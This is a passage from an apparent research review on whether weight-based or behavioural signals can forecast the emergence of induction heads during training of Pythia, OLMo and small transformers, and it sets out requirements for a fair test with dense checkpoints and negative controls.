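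Xu also tried measures computed from the weights alone, including the stable rank of each head's output matrix. At the final checkpoint, this stable rank correlated modestly with the effective rank of the head's outputs (rank correlation 0.32 across 640 heads). None of the weight measures predicted well how selectively a head performed induction (correlations were at most 0.29 in absolute value). This is a limited test of weight spectra because Xu used only the output matrix, not the OV matrix.

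### Induction heads change during training

Li and Xu both chose heads at the final checkpoint and traced them backwards. Xu then searched each checkpoint separately and found that many of the first induction heads were not among the final ones. To measure the overlap, Xu divided the number of heads in both the first and final circuits by the number in either. The result was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE. With stricter or looser definitions of an induction head, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

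The models reached this low overlap in different ways. OLMo 1B added heads and lost none. In OLMoE, attention to B from the two heads that were strongest at the first public checkpoint fell from 165 and 156 times the uniform level to 3 and 1 times by the end of training. Each model comes from a single run, so another run might lose different heads.

Xu silenced the early heads to check whether they had mattered. In Pythia 1B, silencing the heads that later lost the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but did not lower it at the end of training, by which time those heads had become attention sinks.

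In OLMoE, however, one of the two strongest early heads lost the pattern and still contributed. It came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, but silencing it at the end of training lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of only 4.8%. A test that measures only attention to B would therefore miss part of the working circuit.

Tracing the final induction heads backwards leaves out the heads that performed the behaviour first. It also can't show how many other heads had the same early rise but never became induction heads, because it follows only heads that eventually acquired the behaviour.

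Li's main result is less vulnerable to this problem because the previous-token head that Li traced was already fully active by step 1,000, and Xu found little turnover among previous-token heads in the two models that use all their parameters for every token. But Li also measured composition scores between this head and the final induction heads. If some of those induction heads joined late, as they may have, their scores would rise later than the connection in the original circuit.

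### What a fair test requires

A convincing test of a data-free detector would need four things:

1. **Dense checkpoints.** They must be close enough together to show which change came first. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that Pythia's public checkpoints were too coarse to follow induction heads in detail, so the researchers trained a small transformer and saved it frequently.
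2. **Negative controls.** Some networks must never acquire the behaviour, so that one can count false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per head would flag about four heads at every checkpoint of Pythia-410m.
3. **Rules fixed beforehand.** Researchers must choose the measure, the threshold and the way of selecting heads before they see the test runs.
4. **A simple behavioural comparison.** If running a few test inputs gives the same warning equally early, the weights add little.

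A behavioural probe gives some warning in public models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured previous-token attention in five Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, this attention had reached 0.37, but the models predicted repeated text hardly better than new text. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, they could copy. At 1.07 billion tokens too, the sine share in Li's study still ranked near the bottom, so the simple probe outperformed the weight signature.

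The probe also gave early warning in two generations of OLMo models. In OLMo-2, previous-token attention was already above Howe's threshold at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. The model could copy at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens, but the two checkpoints are too far apart to measure how early the warning came.

Public checkpoints can't show whether a detector predicts when a particular run will acquire induction. In all five Pythia models, induction appeared at the same checkpoint, about 2.1 billion tokens into training, so always guessing that checkpoint, without looking at the weights, would have been right every time.

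This also limits a result from *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), which fitted a formula to five Pythia models and used early previous-token attention to predict when a capability would appear in six others. The median error was about 5%, compared with 42.5% when the formula used randomly chosen heads. But Dong estimated the true times by interpolating between checkpoints, so if a capability appears between steps 512 and 1,000, its timing has not been observed to within 5%.

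### A forecasting test with negative controls

To test forecasts for individual runs, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starts. Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Howe logged all 45 networks frequently and published the rules for each test before running it.

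The signal was a first-layer head's attention to the previous token. When it reached 0.10, the rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. On fresh runs, induction appeared within this interval in all 10 wider models trained on less repetitive text and in 9 of 10 models trained on a new artificial language. These tests produced no false alarms.

The training loss was just as good at ranking the original 30 runs by when they would acquire induction, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps instead of 975. So ranking runs correctly doesn't by itself show that a detector gives useful warning.

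The fixed interval worked only because those new settings barely changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the signal and induction. Howe then found that induction usually appeared at a training step about 1.19 times that of the signal. A range based on this ratio correctly predicted when induction would appear in all five runs at another learning rate.

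Howe also designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. The signal gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn induction from this language. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well removed all 10 false alarms. In the networks that could learn induction, the combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

Howe's study comes closest to meeting the four requirements, but it tested only one ability, in small networks trained on artificial data. Its signal is also not data-free, because it requires test inputs. In Howe's separate grokking experiments, a spectral measure that needed no labels mainly detected the experimenter's intervention. It had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs.

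The same small transformers could provide a fair test of a weight measure. A measure that detects only previous-token heads would probably fail in the language that gave 10 false alarms. A composition score might do better, because it also requires a later head that uses the previous-token head's output. But the score would improve on the behavioural probe only if it rose before previous-token attention did, and Li found that it rose afterwards in the Pythia checkpoints.
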